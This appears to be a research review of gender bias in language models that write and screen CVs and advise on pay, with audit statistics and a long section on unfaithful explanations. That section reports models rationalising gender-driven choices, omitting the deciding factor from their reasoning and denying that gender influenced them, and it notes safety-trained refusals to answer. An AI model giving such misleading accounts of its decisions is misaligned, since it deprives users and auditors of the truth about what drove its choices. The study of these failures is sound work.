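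Asking a model to choose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" with no other information is useful for finding out which jobs it associates with which gender. In that respect, the design is more like the pronoun tests than an audit with CVs. Its percentages are poor estimates of how the same models would treat real applicants, because nobody hires with so little information.

### When a model writes the CV and then scores it

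For *Automating inequality?*, published online in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, a team from Bocconi University in Milan had models write CVs for men and women, then had models score the applicants and recommend pay. Bias can enter at either stage, and an audit that starts from a finished CV misses the first. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. They wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, or 60 per model and occupation.

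The team registered the project in advance, in May 2024, as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass et al., 2024). They planned 45,000 CVs and three conditions, in which the model would be told that the applicant was a woman, that the applicant was a man, or nothing about gender. The main outcomes were gender differences in the CVs and in the rate at which they passed screening. Registration makes it harder to choose outcomes after seeing the results. But the public entry does not mention pay or a breakdown by the share of women in an occupation, so it offers less protection for those findings.

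The models' CVs for women emphasised friendliness, helpfulness to colleagues and willingness to take on extra duties more often than their CVs for men did. These qualities rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, and trained a classifier to guess from the remaining words whether each CV was for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes, this figure applies to the generated CVs and does not show how well an employer could tell the gender of a real applicant.

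The differences in content shrank when the prompt gave details of the applicant's education and experience. This suggests that models rely on stereotypes most when they have to invent the facts. Consistent with this, earlier research reported by Stanford University (2025) found that when ChatGPT wrote CVs for imaginary people from the same starting information, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men.

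At the screening stage, the average gap in scores between men and women across all 98 occupations was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. In a simulated first selection round for the occupations with less than 10% women, a woman's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's.

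Both the text of the CV and the applicant's stated gender contributed to the gaps. Researchers can separate the two effects by changing the stated gender on the same CV. Suppose a CV written for a man scores 80 when the applicant is listed as a man and 79 when the applicant is listed as a woman. A CV written for a woman and listed as hers scores 78. The total gap is 2 points, of which 1 comes from the stated gender and 1 from the text. An employer who hides applicants' gender would remove only the point that comes from the stated gender.

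Telling a model to be gender-neutral barely changed the scores. When told to favour women, it raised their scores by more than 20% in every kind of occupation, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, an AI researcher at Toulouse Business School, in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). That increase is more than seven times the gap that needed correcting in the male-dominated occupations, and it enlarged the advantage women already had in the female-dominated ones. More detail about the applicant had made the CVs more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring them.

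The experiments used only English prompts, an American frame of reference and fictitious applicants. The results therefore show how these models behave when they write and screen CVs without human involvement, but not how many women have lost interviews as a result.

### Pay

Models favour men more consistently when they recommend pay than when they choose candidates. In the Bocconi experiments, models that knew the applicant's gender recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real gender pay gap is especially wide, the difference reached about $186 a month, or 3.7%. These differences are much smaller than the real pay gap, as Carrasco Farré points out. But an applicant who asks a chatbot what salary to request cannot know that it would have suggested more to a man, and may start the negotiation from the lower figure.

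When prompts used men's and women's names instead of stating gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in the occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for women. An audit that used only names would therefore be wrong about how GPT 5.4 treats an applicant who states her gender.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) obtained similar figures with older models in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families then estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men than for women across all ten combinations of model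 and role. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

But the male and female versions also differed in wording. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 300 of the CVs and four models, varying the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the estimate for every model in both roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this second effect was clear, it made up between a third and three fifths of the total gap. These results support the Bocconi finding that both text and stated gender matter. They also show that the headline gap would have been much smaller if men and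 women had described themselves in the same words.

A model can favour women in hiring but men in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same CVs under different names. The models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times more likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for a man. One possible explanation, which these experiments do not test, is that post-training discouraged models from rejecting women without changing what they had learned about salaries from text in which women earn less.

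Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports on a larger study of salary advice, in which researchers from Harvard and MIT analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that the same candidate gets very different advice depending on gender. The story presents this as a risk to American women when they negotiate pay. The direction of the gap agrees with the other pay studies, but the large number of responses shows only how precisely the researchers could measure the gap, not how large it was.

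### How opposite gaps cancel

A model can be biased in every occupation and still have an average gender gap of zero. In this invented example, a model screens 1,000 CVs for each of two jobs, and each CV has a male and a female version.

| Job | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's pass rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | −5 points |
| Nursery teacher | 450 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | +5 points |
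| Both jobs | 950 of 2,000 | 950 of 2,000 | 0 points |

At least 100 CVs failed only because of the applicant's gender, even though the bottom row shows perfect equality. The advantage women have as nursery teachers does not help women who want to be electricians.

New York City's Local Law 144, which Gao and colleagues described in June 2026 as in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. The standard measure in these audits is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example, women's impact ratio is 0.90 for electricians but 1.00 for the two jobs together. The city's rules require figures by sex and by race, but not by occupation. If employers use a tool for many kinds of job, an audit can therefore report a ratio near 1 even when the tool is biased in nearly all of them.

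Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased, because among real applicants, men and women apply for different jobs. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply to be electricians, and 100 men and 900 women apply to be nursery teachers. The tool ignores gender and accepts half of the electricians but only a fifth of the nursery teachers, because nursery teaching has fewer vacancies. It accepts 470 men and 230 women, so the impact ratio is 0.49. A single ratio for all jobs therefore reflects both the tool's behaviour and differences in which jobs people apply for and how competitive those jobs are.

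Carrasco Farré and the Bocconi researchers both recommend auditing each occupation separately. This is difficult with real applicants, because the occupations where women do worst are those where few women apply. If half of the men pass, an audit needs about 1,700 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.8 percentage points. A gender swap test avoids this problem, since an auditor can create as many applications from female electricians as necessary.

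Even within one occupation, the same percentage-point gap between men's and women's pass rates can produce different impact ratios. The impact ratio is the lower pass rate divided by the higher one, and American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women pass, the gap is 4.8 points and the ratio is 0.90, which is above that threshold. If the employer is more selective and 20% of men and 15.2% of women pass, the gap is the same but the ratio is 0.76. An audit should report the gap, the ratio and both pass rates.

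Legal pressure for such evidence is growing. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A near-zero average across occupations would be weak evidence in a tool's defence if the claims concerned one occupation.

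### Why the studies disagree

Carrasco Farré believes that cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It would do so if all models penalised whichever sex is in the minority and the studies merely covered different jobs. A study of teaching would then find a preference for women and a study of construction a preference for men. The results can be compared by task and by whether the direction changes with the occupation:

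| Study | Task | Average result | Pattern across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Pick one of two CVs | Woman picked 56.9% of the time | Women favoured across all 70 |
| VoxDev (An and colleagues) | Score one CV | Women 0.45 points higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Women favoured in male- and female-dominated jobs |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to one CV | From 1.9 points for men to 5.8 for women | No breakdown |
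| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Pick Mr. X or Ms. X | Woman picked 1.4% to 87.3% of the time | Follows traditional roles |
| *Automating inequality?* | Score a CV written by a model | Near zero | Minority sex penalised |

The table shows that cancelling can be only part of the explanation. Rozado found a preference for women even in male-dominated jobs, as did An and colleagues, and *JobFair* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against men even in construction. If the models always put the minority sex at a disadvantage, they should have favoured men in those jobs.

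It helps to separate two quantities, much as with the level and order of jobs in stories:

gap in a job = general preference + sorting × (women's share of the job − 50%)

A positive gap here favours women. Only the second term, the sorting by job, can cancel out across occupations, because it is negative in male-dominated jobs and positive in female-dominated ones. In the Bocconi study, the general preference is close to zero, so the sorting determines which gender is favoured in each job. A strong enough general preference for women could outweigh the sorting in every job. A study of the same 98 occupations would then find an advantage for women in all of them, though a smaller one for electricians than for nurses.

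The general preference clearly depends on the model. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave all six of their models the same advertisements, and Gao and colleagues gave all of theirs the same candidates to judge, so the choice of jobs cannot explain the differences between models within either study. The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's study, Llama 3.1 recommended women for 11% of the jobs when instructed to adopt a disagreeable personality, and for over 95% when instructed to be highly open to new experience.

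Results also depend on the task format. The most direct evidence is Rozado's comparison of forced choices with separate scores, which used the same models and CVs for both. The type of decision matters as well, since models that prefer to hire women may still recommend paying them less. Keita and colleagues also cite experiments by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context led models to favour women and Black applicants by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

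The Bocconi study is the best evidence that preferences for men and women cancel out across occupations, because it tests many occupations and recent models with one design. But it gives no reason to think that the earlier preference for women resulted from the researchers' choice of jobs. Its models were mostly newer, and its CVs contained gendered wording that Rozado had tried to exclude. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers could test the Bocconi models on Rozado's 700 CVs, asking each model to score the CVs separately and also to choose between pairs.

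## Explanations given after a biased choice

A model asked to explain its choice of job candidate will usually give reasons, but these may have had nothing to do with the choice, even if they are fluent. The pronoun sentences that Kotek and colleagues wrote in 2023 are well suited to checking this because the researchers could change one word and keep everything else the same.

After each answer, the researchers asked whether "he" or "she" could refer to the other person instead. The four models agreed in 64%, 82%, 26% and 85% of cases. Most of the other replies were a plain no, including 72% of all the third model's replies, and a few suggested that the pronoun referred to somebody outside the sentence. Agreement doesn't prove that a model had detected the ambiguity, because the question is leading and models tend to agree with users. Asking the same question about sentences with only one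 possible reading would have measured that tendency, but the paper reports no such check.

Two researchers then independently sorted each of the 720 replies into one of seven kinds of explanation, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Explanation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence is ambiguous | 19 | 49 | 28 | 147 | 243 |
| The situation makes one reading likelier | 60 | 61 | 25 | 19 | 165 |
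| Gender | 28 | 26 | 24 | 11 | 89 |
| The pronoun refers to the subject | 38 | 23 | 17 | 0 | 78 |
| None, only the answer again | 5 | 6 | 66 | 0 | 77 |
| The pronoun refers to the nearest noun, the object | 26 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 59 |
| Confused | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Over 80% of Model 4's later replies described the ambiguity, although over 99% of its first answers had given a single reading. A user who accepted the first answer would not have learned that another reading existed. Models 1 and 2 agreed that the other reading was possible far more often than they cited ambiguity, and they commonly added a reason why their first answer was still more likely.

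About a fifth of the replies appealed to grammar. Only three models did this, in a quarter of their replies. These appeals were all wrong as claims that the sentence allows only one reading. Preferring the subject has some basis, since people tend to read a pronoun as referring to the subject, but the models cited the subject in some replies and the object in others.

### The professor and the teaching assistant

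In one version of a sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" can't go home until the grading is done. The model chose the professor and explained that "he" refers to the closest noun, "professor". When the pronoun was "she", the model chose the teaching assistant and gave the same explanation, but now named "teaching assistant" as the closest noun. The second explanation is false, because only the word "that" separates "professor" from the pronoun, while four words separate "assistant" from it.

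The stated rule, "choose the closest noun", can't have produced both answers. The two sentences have the same nouns in the same places, so the rule gives "professor" for both, but the model's answers differed. This argument only works out what the rule implies, so it requires no theory of what happens inside the model.

The actual cause of the answers is harder to establish. The rule may have played a part in the "he" version, where it gives the answer the model chose. With only one pair of sentences, the difference could also be chance, although the models' answers rarely changed between runs. If it wasn't chance, the pronoun caused it, because nothing else changed. But one pair can't show whether the model linked "he" to professors or to the more senior person.

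Kotek and colleagues also argue that "teaching assistant" could count as the closest noun only if something excluded "professor", and that gender is the only grammatical feature that could do so. This would follow if the explanation described a real search for a noun. But the explanation may be a stock sentence about pronouns with the chosen answer filled in, in which case its wording would not show what caused the choice.

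The reason could also change while the answer stayed the same. Another reply about the "he" version justified choosing "professor" by calling it the subject of the sentence, but it is the object.

### Explanations that mention gender

Each model gave explicitly gendered explanations about 5% to 15% of the time. Some were based on the claim that the nurse was the only female person in the sentence, and others on grammatical agreement, as if "research scientist" were a masculine noun. In one reply, the model wrote that "she" could refer to the research scientist, but illustrated this with a rewritten sentence in which the scientist was "he".

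Occasionally a language model invented a person, though never a wife. When asked whether "he" could refer to a fashion model instead of a movie director, one suggested that the fashion model might be married to a man who is also a director, and that "he" might be this husband. Kotek and colleagues interpret such replies as a way to avoid giving a woman a stereotypically male job, but this reply avoids making the fashion model a man.

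These explanations are the most openly stereotyped and may also be the most accurate. The rule "choose the person whose job goes with that gender" correctly predicts that the answer will change when the pronoun does, while the grammatical rules do not. An overseer who looked only for sexist explanations would catch some of the replies that reveal the bias but miss replies that give an innocent reason for a biased choice.

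### A test for rationalisation

A *rationalisation* is a stated reason that sounds plausible but does not account for the choice it is given for. The professor example suggests a way to detect one with a gender swap test:

1. Record the model's choice and its reason.
2. Restate the reason as a rule that would apply to any similar case.
3. Swap the genders, and leave everything the rule refers to unchanged.
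4. Run both versions many times and compare the choices.

If the rule predicts the same choice in both versions but the model's choices follow gender, the reason is a rationalisation. Repeating the comparison matters because a model that picked one of two candidates at random would change its choice in half of all single comparisons, and its explanations would look like rationalisations of a gender bias that didn't exist.

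In an influential early study of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA, which ask about two people without giving enough information to choose between them. They added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying, so that either answer could seem reasonable. They found that models could use this evidence to justify a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends this study.

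The best-known number from that study, a drop in accuracy of up to 36%, measures the effect of answer position, not social bias. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues also reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position. The drop in accuracy shows how strongly an unmentioned factor can affect answers.

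Matton and colleagues applied the same idea to hiring. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was 54, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was 26, enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders.

| Version | Candidate A chosen | Candidate B chosen |
|---|---|---|
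| A is a man, B is a woman | 26% | 74% |
| A is a woman, B is a man | 70% | 30% |

Averaged over both versions, the woman won 72% of the time and Candidate A won 48% of the time. Gender therefore strongly affected the choice, while the differences in age and character had almost no effect.

The explanations, however, never cited gender. They cited traits or skills in 85% of cases in one version and 83% in the other, and age in 62% and 72%. In one printed example, the model chose the younger woman and gave her problem-solving skills as the deciding factor. In another, it chose the older woman and gave her age and experience as the deciding factor. Each reason is sensible on its own, but Candidate A is 54 in both versions, so a model that consistently preferred experience would have chosen Candidate A both times.

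To measure this over many questions, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each piece of information in a question. Its *causal effect* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with the information changed and its original answers. Its *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that treat the information as a reason. For gender in the nursing example, the causal effect is

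0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

and the explanation-implied effect is zero. The correlation between the two numbers, over all the information in a question, measures how *faithful* the explanations are. A value near 1 means that the explanations mostly cite what really affects the answer.

On 30 of the social-bias questions, this score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The margins of error, about ±0.3, are too wide to rank the models. Explanations from the two GPT models consistently cited what people were doing and left out who they were, regardless of which had the larger effect on the answer.

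Some of these explanations concealed caution rather than a stereotype. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that it was impossible to tell, and the GPT models cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but the GPT models frequently chose the man who had asked for help, so ambiguity alone can't have been why they declined to choose before. Matton and colleagues attribute the change to safety training, which teaches models not to answer potentially harmful questions.

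### Newer models

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar rationalisations in a moral dilemma. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Following its stated principle would have meant continuing in both versions, but the model spared the women each time. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so the example shows that such rationalisations occur in these models but doesn't show how often.

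Mayne and colleagues also looked for misleading explanations more generally, in seven sets of questions about subjects such as health, business and ethics. Five other models predicted how the tested model would answer a slightly altered question. The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if every predictor that read it predicted the wrong answer. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Social bias doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the task was to predict a person's income, changing the person's sex did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did.

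Asking a model directly whether gender affected its decision is not much more informative. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini denied any influence in all of its replies, Qwen3-Max in 99.9% and Qwen3-14B in 92%, even though changing the genders could change their decisions. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged a direct or indirect influence in 96% of its replies. Because each model gave nearly the same answer every time, the answers don't help identify which decisions gender changed.

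The tone of an explanation can also mislead. In the salary experiments by Keita and colleagues, the models wrote a short rationale for each candidate, using more warm adjectives and fewer agentic ones for the female versions of the CVs. Most of this difference came from gendered wording in the CVs, which the models echoed. When that wording was the same, the name, title and pronouns could still change the salary estimate but seldom changed the tone of the rationale, so an auditor who read only the rationales would have missed the effect on salary.

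Reasons written before a decision can have the same problem. In a university admissions test by Arcuschin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected a male applicant with perfect grades and called his SAT score of 1130 a "significant hurdle". It accepted the same application with female pronouns, so the score can't have ruled out admission by itself. Here too, a single pair of decisions could differ by chance.

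### People who redefine merit

Psychologists had found a similar pattern in people long before. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to evaluate a man or a woman for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but lacked street experience. Participants considered education more important when the male applicant had it than when he didn't. They made no such adjustment for the female applicant. When the job was professor of women's studies, participants shifted the criteria in favour of women instead.

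The participants changed their view of which strengths the job required, but did not claim that the man and the woman had different strengths. GPT-3.5's explanations in the nursing example follow the same pattern, since experience was decisive when the older candidate was a woman and problem-solving was decisive when the younger one was. In both experiments, each judgement looks reasonable on its own, and only comparing judgements across genders reveals the bias.

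The comparison is weaker for causes. When Uhlmann and Cohen had participants commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the flexible criteria helped produce the biased choices rather than merely excusing them afterwards. In the professor example, the model explained its choice only after making it, so the explanation can't have contributed. The answers to the social-bias questions are a closer match, because Matton and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning first. To repeat the commitment experiment with a model, researchers could have it set the criteria for a job before it sees any candidates and check whether the gender gap shrinks.

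Uhlmann and Cohen's account also depends on people preferring one gender for a job while wanting to believe that they judge on merit. None of the experiments on models shows a comparable wish to appear fair. Training may well reward explanations that sound fair, but a model trained this way could produce the same text without any such wish.

### Whether a model can rationalise

Some readers will object to the word "rationalisation" because in everyday use it implies a motive, such as protecting one's self-image. A language model's explanation is predicted text like the rest of its output, so it may be wrong to treat it as a report of anything.

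Kotek and colleagues largely concede this. They write that the explanations are themselves only probable continuations and don't reflect "true reasoning or any values". They also can't be certain that gender itself drove the choices, or rule out that the companies' own rules altered some replies.

Word prediction can explain how a model can rationalise without a motive. Once a model has answered "the teaching assistant", that answer is part of the text it continues. People who have just given an answer usually go on to support it, so supporting reasons are a likely continuation, whatever produced the answer. A model can also explain itself falsely when no bias is involved. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined an approximate lookup, for numbers near 36 and near 60, with other calculations. When asked how it had found the answer,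 the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

A model may rationalise a choice even when it writes its reasons first. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that a model may settle on a conclusion early and then generate an argument for it. The evidence comes from pairs of questions that can't both have the answer "no", such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered "no" to both and switched arguments to do so. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found many misleading explanations of a different kind, in which the reasoning pointed to the correct answer but the model then gave another. These are inconsistencies rather than rationalisations, because the stated reasons don't even appear to support the choice.

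The objection goes too far, however, if it implies that explanations contain no information because they are predicted text. Mayne and colleagues tested this by calculating how much an explanation helps another model to predict the first model's answers:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, a gain of 33%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller when the explanation came from a model in another family that had given the same answer, so a model's explanation of its own answer contains a little information that another model's doesn't. The average gain was lowest for the moral dilemmas, where people would most want to know whether gender had mattered. The average for those was 6%, compared with 43% for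 questions about diabetes.

The definition of rationalisation used here is based on behaviour, so it doesn't require a motive or knowledge of the model's internal workings. A reason fails the test if it predicts one choice and the model makes another after a gender swap, as happens with "the closest noun" and "no active measures". Passing is much weaker evidence, because Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and how they combine, and a single swap can't establish that. Some reasons are also too vague to test. In 165 of the replies that Kotek and colleagues collected, the model cited the context of the sentence, which often doesn't provide a rule precise enough to predict a choice.

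## Reasoning written before a hiring decision

Reasoning that a model writes before it decides (its chain of thought) can influence the decision, unlike an explanation written afterwards. In experiments, this reasoning often didn't mention gender even when gender shifted the decisions, so an employer who reads it could miss the bias. Writing out the reasoning first reduced bias in some models and tests and increased it in others.

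### How to find a factor that the reasoning leaves out

An *unverbalised bias* is a factor that measurably shifts a model's decisions but that the model seldom cites as a reason in its chain of thought. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for such factors and ran it on seven models, which judged CVs, loan applications and university applications. In the hiring task, the models read 1,336 CVs and decided whether to interview each person for the same software engineering job. The search works like this:

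1. A language model reads 30 of the CVs and lists factors that might sway a biased reader, such as gender, location or fluency in Spanish. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. Another model writes two versions of each CV that should differ in only one factor, for example "He/him" in one and "She/her" in the other.
3. The tested model reasons about each version separately and decides. The useful cases are the *flipped pairs*, in which it accepts one version and rejects the other.
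4. A further model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs and judges whether it cites the factor as a reason.
5. A significance test shows whether the flips favour one version more than chance would explain.

Many factors are hard to change on their own. For example, a longer CV usually contains more achievements. Pairs meant to test the prestige of a school also changed the level of the degree, with a bachelor's degree from Harvard in one version and a lower degree from a community college in the other. An automatic check removed 167 of the 257 hiring factors for problems of this kind. Gender passed because changing a name or pronoun doesn't affect the rest of the CV.

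Auditors who use this method don't have to guess the bias in advance. It showed, for instance, that the reasoning model QwQ-32B accepted CVs 4 percentage points more often when they mentioned Spanish, which the job didn't require. But the method can only test factors that the first model suggests.

### McNemar's test on flipped pairs

Suppose a model judges all 1,336 CVs in a female and a male version. In 60 pairs it accepts only the woman, and in 22 only the man. The net shift is

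(60 − 22)/1,336 ≈ 2.8 percentage points

If gender made no difference, each of the 82 flipped pairs would be like a coin toss. The expected result would be 41 each way, with a standard deviation of √82/2, or about 4.5. The actual 60 is 4.2 standard deviations too high. McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance, which simplifies to

(60 − 22)²/(60 + 22) = 1,444/82 ≈ 17.6

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 3 times in 100,000.

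The other 1,254 pairs don't appear in the statistic. If the same 60 and 22 flips came from 13,360 pairs, the statistic would still be 17.6, but the shift would be less than 0.3 points. The test therefore measures how sure we can be that there is an effect, and not how large it is. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo audit by Gao and colleagues, the 1,750 pairs won by men and 827 won by women give a statistic of about 330, although the gap was under 2 points. (They use a slightly stricter formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it.)

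A search that tests many factors needs a stricter threshold for significance. With 80 factors and the usual 5% threshold, about four would appear significant by chance even if none had an effect. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the threshold by the number of factors, which for 80 gives 0.06%. A split of 50 to 32 would be significant if gender were the only factor tested, but with 80 factors the split would have to be at least 57 to 25.

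Some flips are random, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and could reach different decisions on the same CV in two runs. Random flips should go both ways equally often, and the test allows for them, but they make individual pairs hard to interpret. If gender only ever helped women in the invented example, all 22 flips towards men would be random, and so would about 22 of the 60 towards women. Gender would have caused only about 38 of the 82 flips, and there would be no way to tell which ones.

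### What counts as unmentioned

Arcuschin and colleagues treat a factor as unmentioned if the model cites it in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, because a reader would at least learn that the model had considered it, but just repeating a fact from the CV does not.

The threshold is lenient partly because the model that checks the reasoning makes mistakes. It agreed with human judges in 84 of 100 test cases, and in most of its errors it reported a citation where people saw none. The exact threshold matters little for most factors, because only 8% of them had a rate between 20% and 40% on the flipped pairs, and most were far above or below that range.

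Noise also affects this measure. Suppose the model in the invented example cited gender in 23 of the 38 pairs where gender mattered and never in the others. Its explanations would be fairly open about gender, but the rate over all 82 pairs would be 28%, so gender would count as unmentioned. The examples that Arcuschin and colleagues describe in detail have rates of 1% to 12%, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the omissions.

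### Hiring results for seven models

The search covered six ways of signalling gender in the hiring task, but not all six with every model. The table lists the advantage for women wherever the effect was significant and the reasoning seldom cited gender. It also lists how many of the six were excluded because the reasoning did cite gender.

| Model | Unmentioned advantage for women, in points | Excluded because the model cited gender |
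|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none found | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none found | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 and 3.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8, 2.8, 3.2 and 5.1 | 2 |

Five of the seven models had at least one unmentioned gender effect, and all the effects favoured women. There were 11 findings and 11 exclusions. An exclusion leaves open whether gender had an effect, because the search drops some factors before testing them for significance. "None found" for Grok means that Grok's reasoning mentioned gender.

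A model counted as talking about gender may still not mention it when explaining most of its decisions. In the university task, Grok cited female gender in 31% and 33% of cases for two ways of signalling it, just above the threshold. Claude cited gender often for some ways of signalling it but rarely for others, so a model's openness about gender can depend on how gender is signalled.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Across all three tasks, the search detected 52 effects of various kinds, and for 17 of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The intervals are probably too wide, so they likely overstate how many of the effects could be zero. The method the paper names for them is meant for two separate groups of people, and it ignores that both versions come from the same CV. In the invented example, if the model accepted 30% of the women, this method would give an interval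 of about −0.6 to 6.3 points, while a calculation that uses the pairing gives 1.5 to 4.2. GPT-4.1's effect of 3.0 points was clear enough to end the testing early, yet its published interval also includes zero.

Arcuschin and colleagues call their effects lower bounds, because such a strict test misses small biases. This is a good reason to think there are more biases than they found, but a poor reason to think the ones they found are larger than measured. Chance often inflates the effects that pass a strict test, so the measured values tend to be too high. The researchers had the CVs rewritten three times for Gemma 3 12B and ran all 1,336 pairs each time. Women had an advantage in every version, but its size depended heavily on the rewriting. It was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points with one way of signalling gender, and 2.4, 1.1 and 0.7 with another.

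These results all concern one software job. Other audits found that the favoured gender can change with the occupation, so the results are weak evidence about hiring nurses or electricians.

On the loan task, the reasoning did mention most of what influenced the decisions. QwQ-32B cited 96 of the 99 factors that significantly affected its decisions, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base model, cited 104 of 107. The three factors each model left out concerned ethnicity, gender or writing style. Training QwQ to reason therefore did not lead it to mention a larger share of the factors on this task, although earlier research by Chua and Evans had found that reasoning models mention the influence of planted hints far more often than ordinary models do.

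### One debt ratio and two verdicts

The clearest example of such reasoning going wrong involves religion in loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 judged two applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one, calling the debt-to-income ratio prohibitive, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed with the applicant's religion.

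In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the figure implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan.

Each verdict looks reasonable on its own, as with GPT-3.5's choices between two nursing candidates. The weight given to each fact changes, and applications with mixed evidence leave plenty of room for that. The verdict in either pair could still have flipped by chance.

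### Whether giving reasons changes the decision

The hiring effects of 3 to 5 points are smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks reported for the same set of CVs. Arcuschin and colleagues see this as consistent with reasoning reducing bias. But their search discarded every case in which the model's output mentioned gender, and those cases may have included the largest effects. A fair comparison would test the same models on the same CVs, with and without reasoning.

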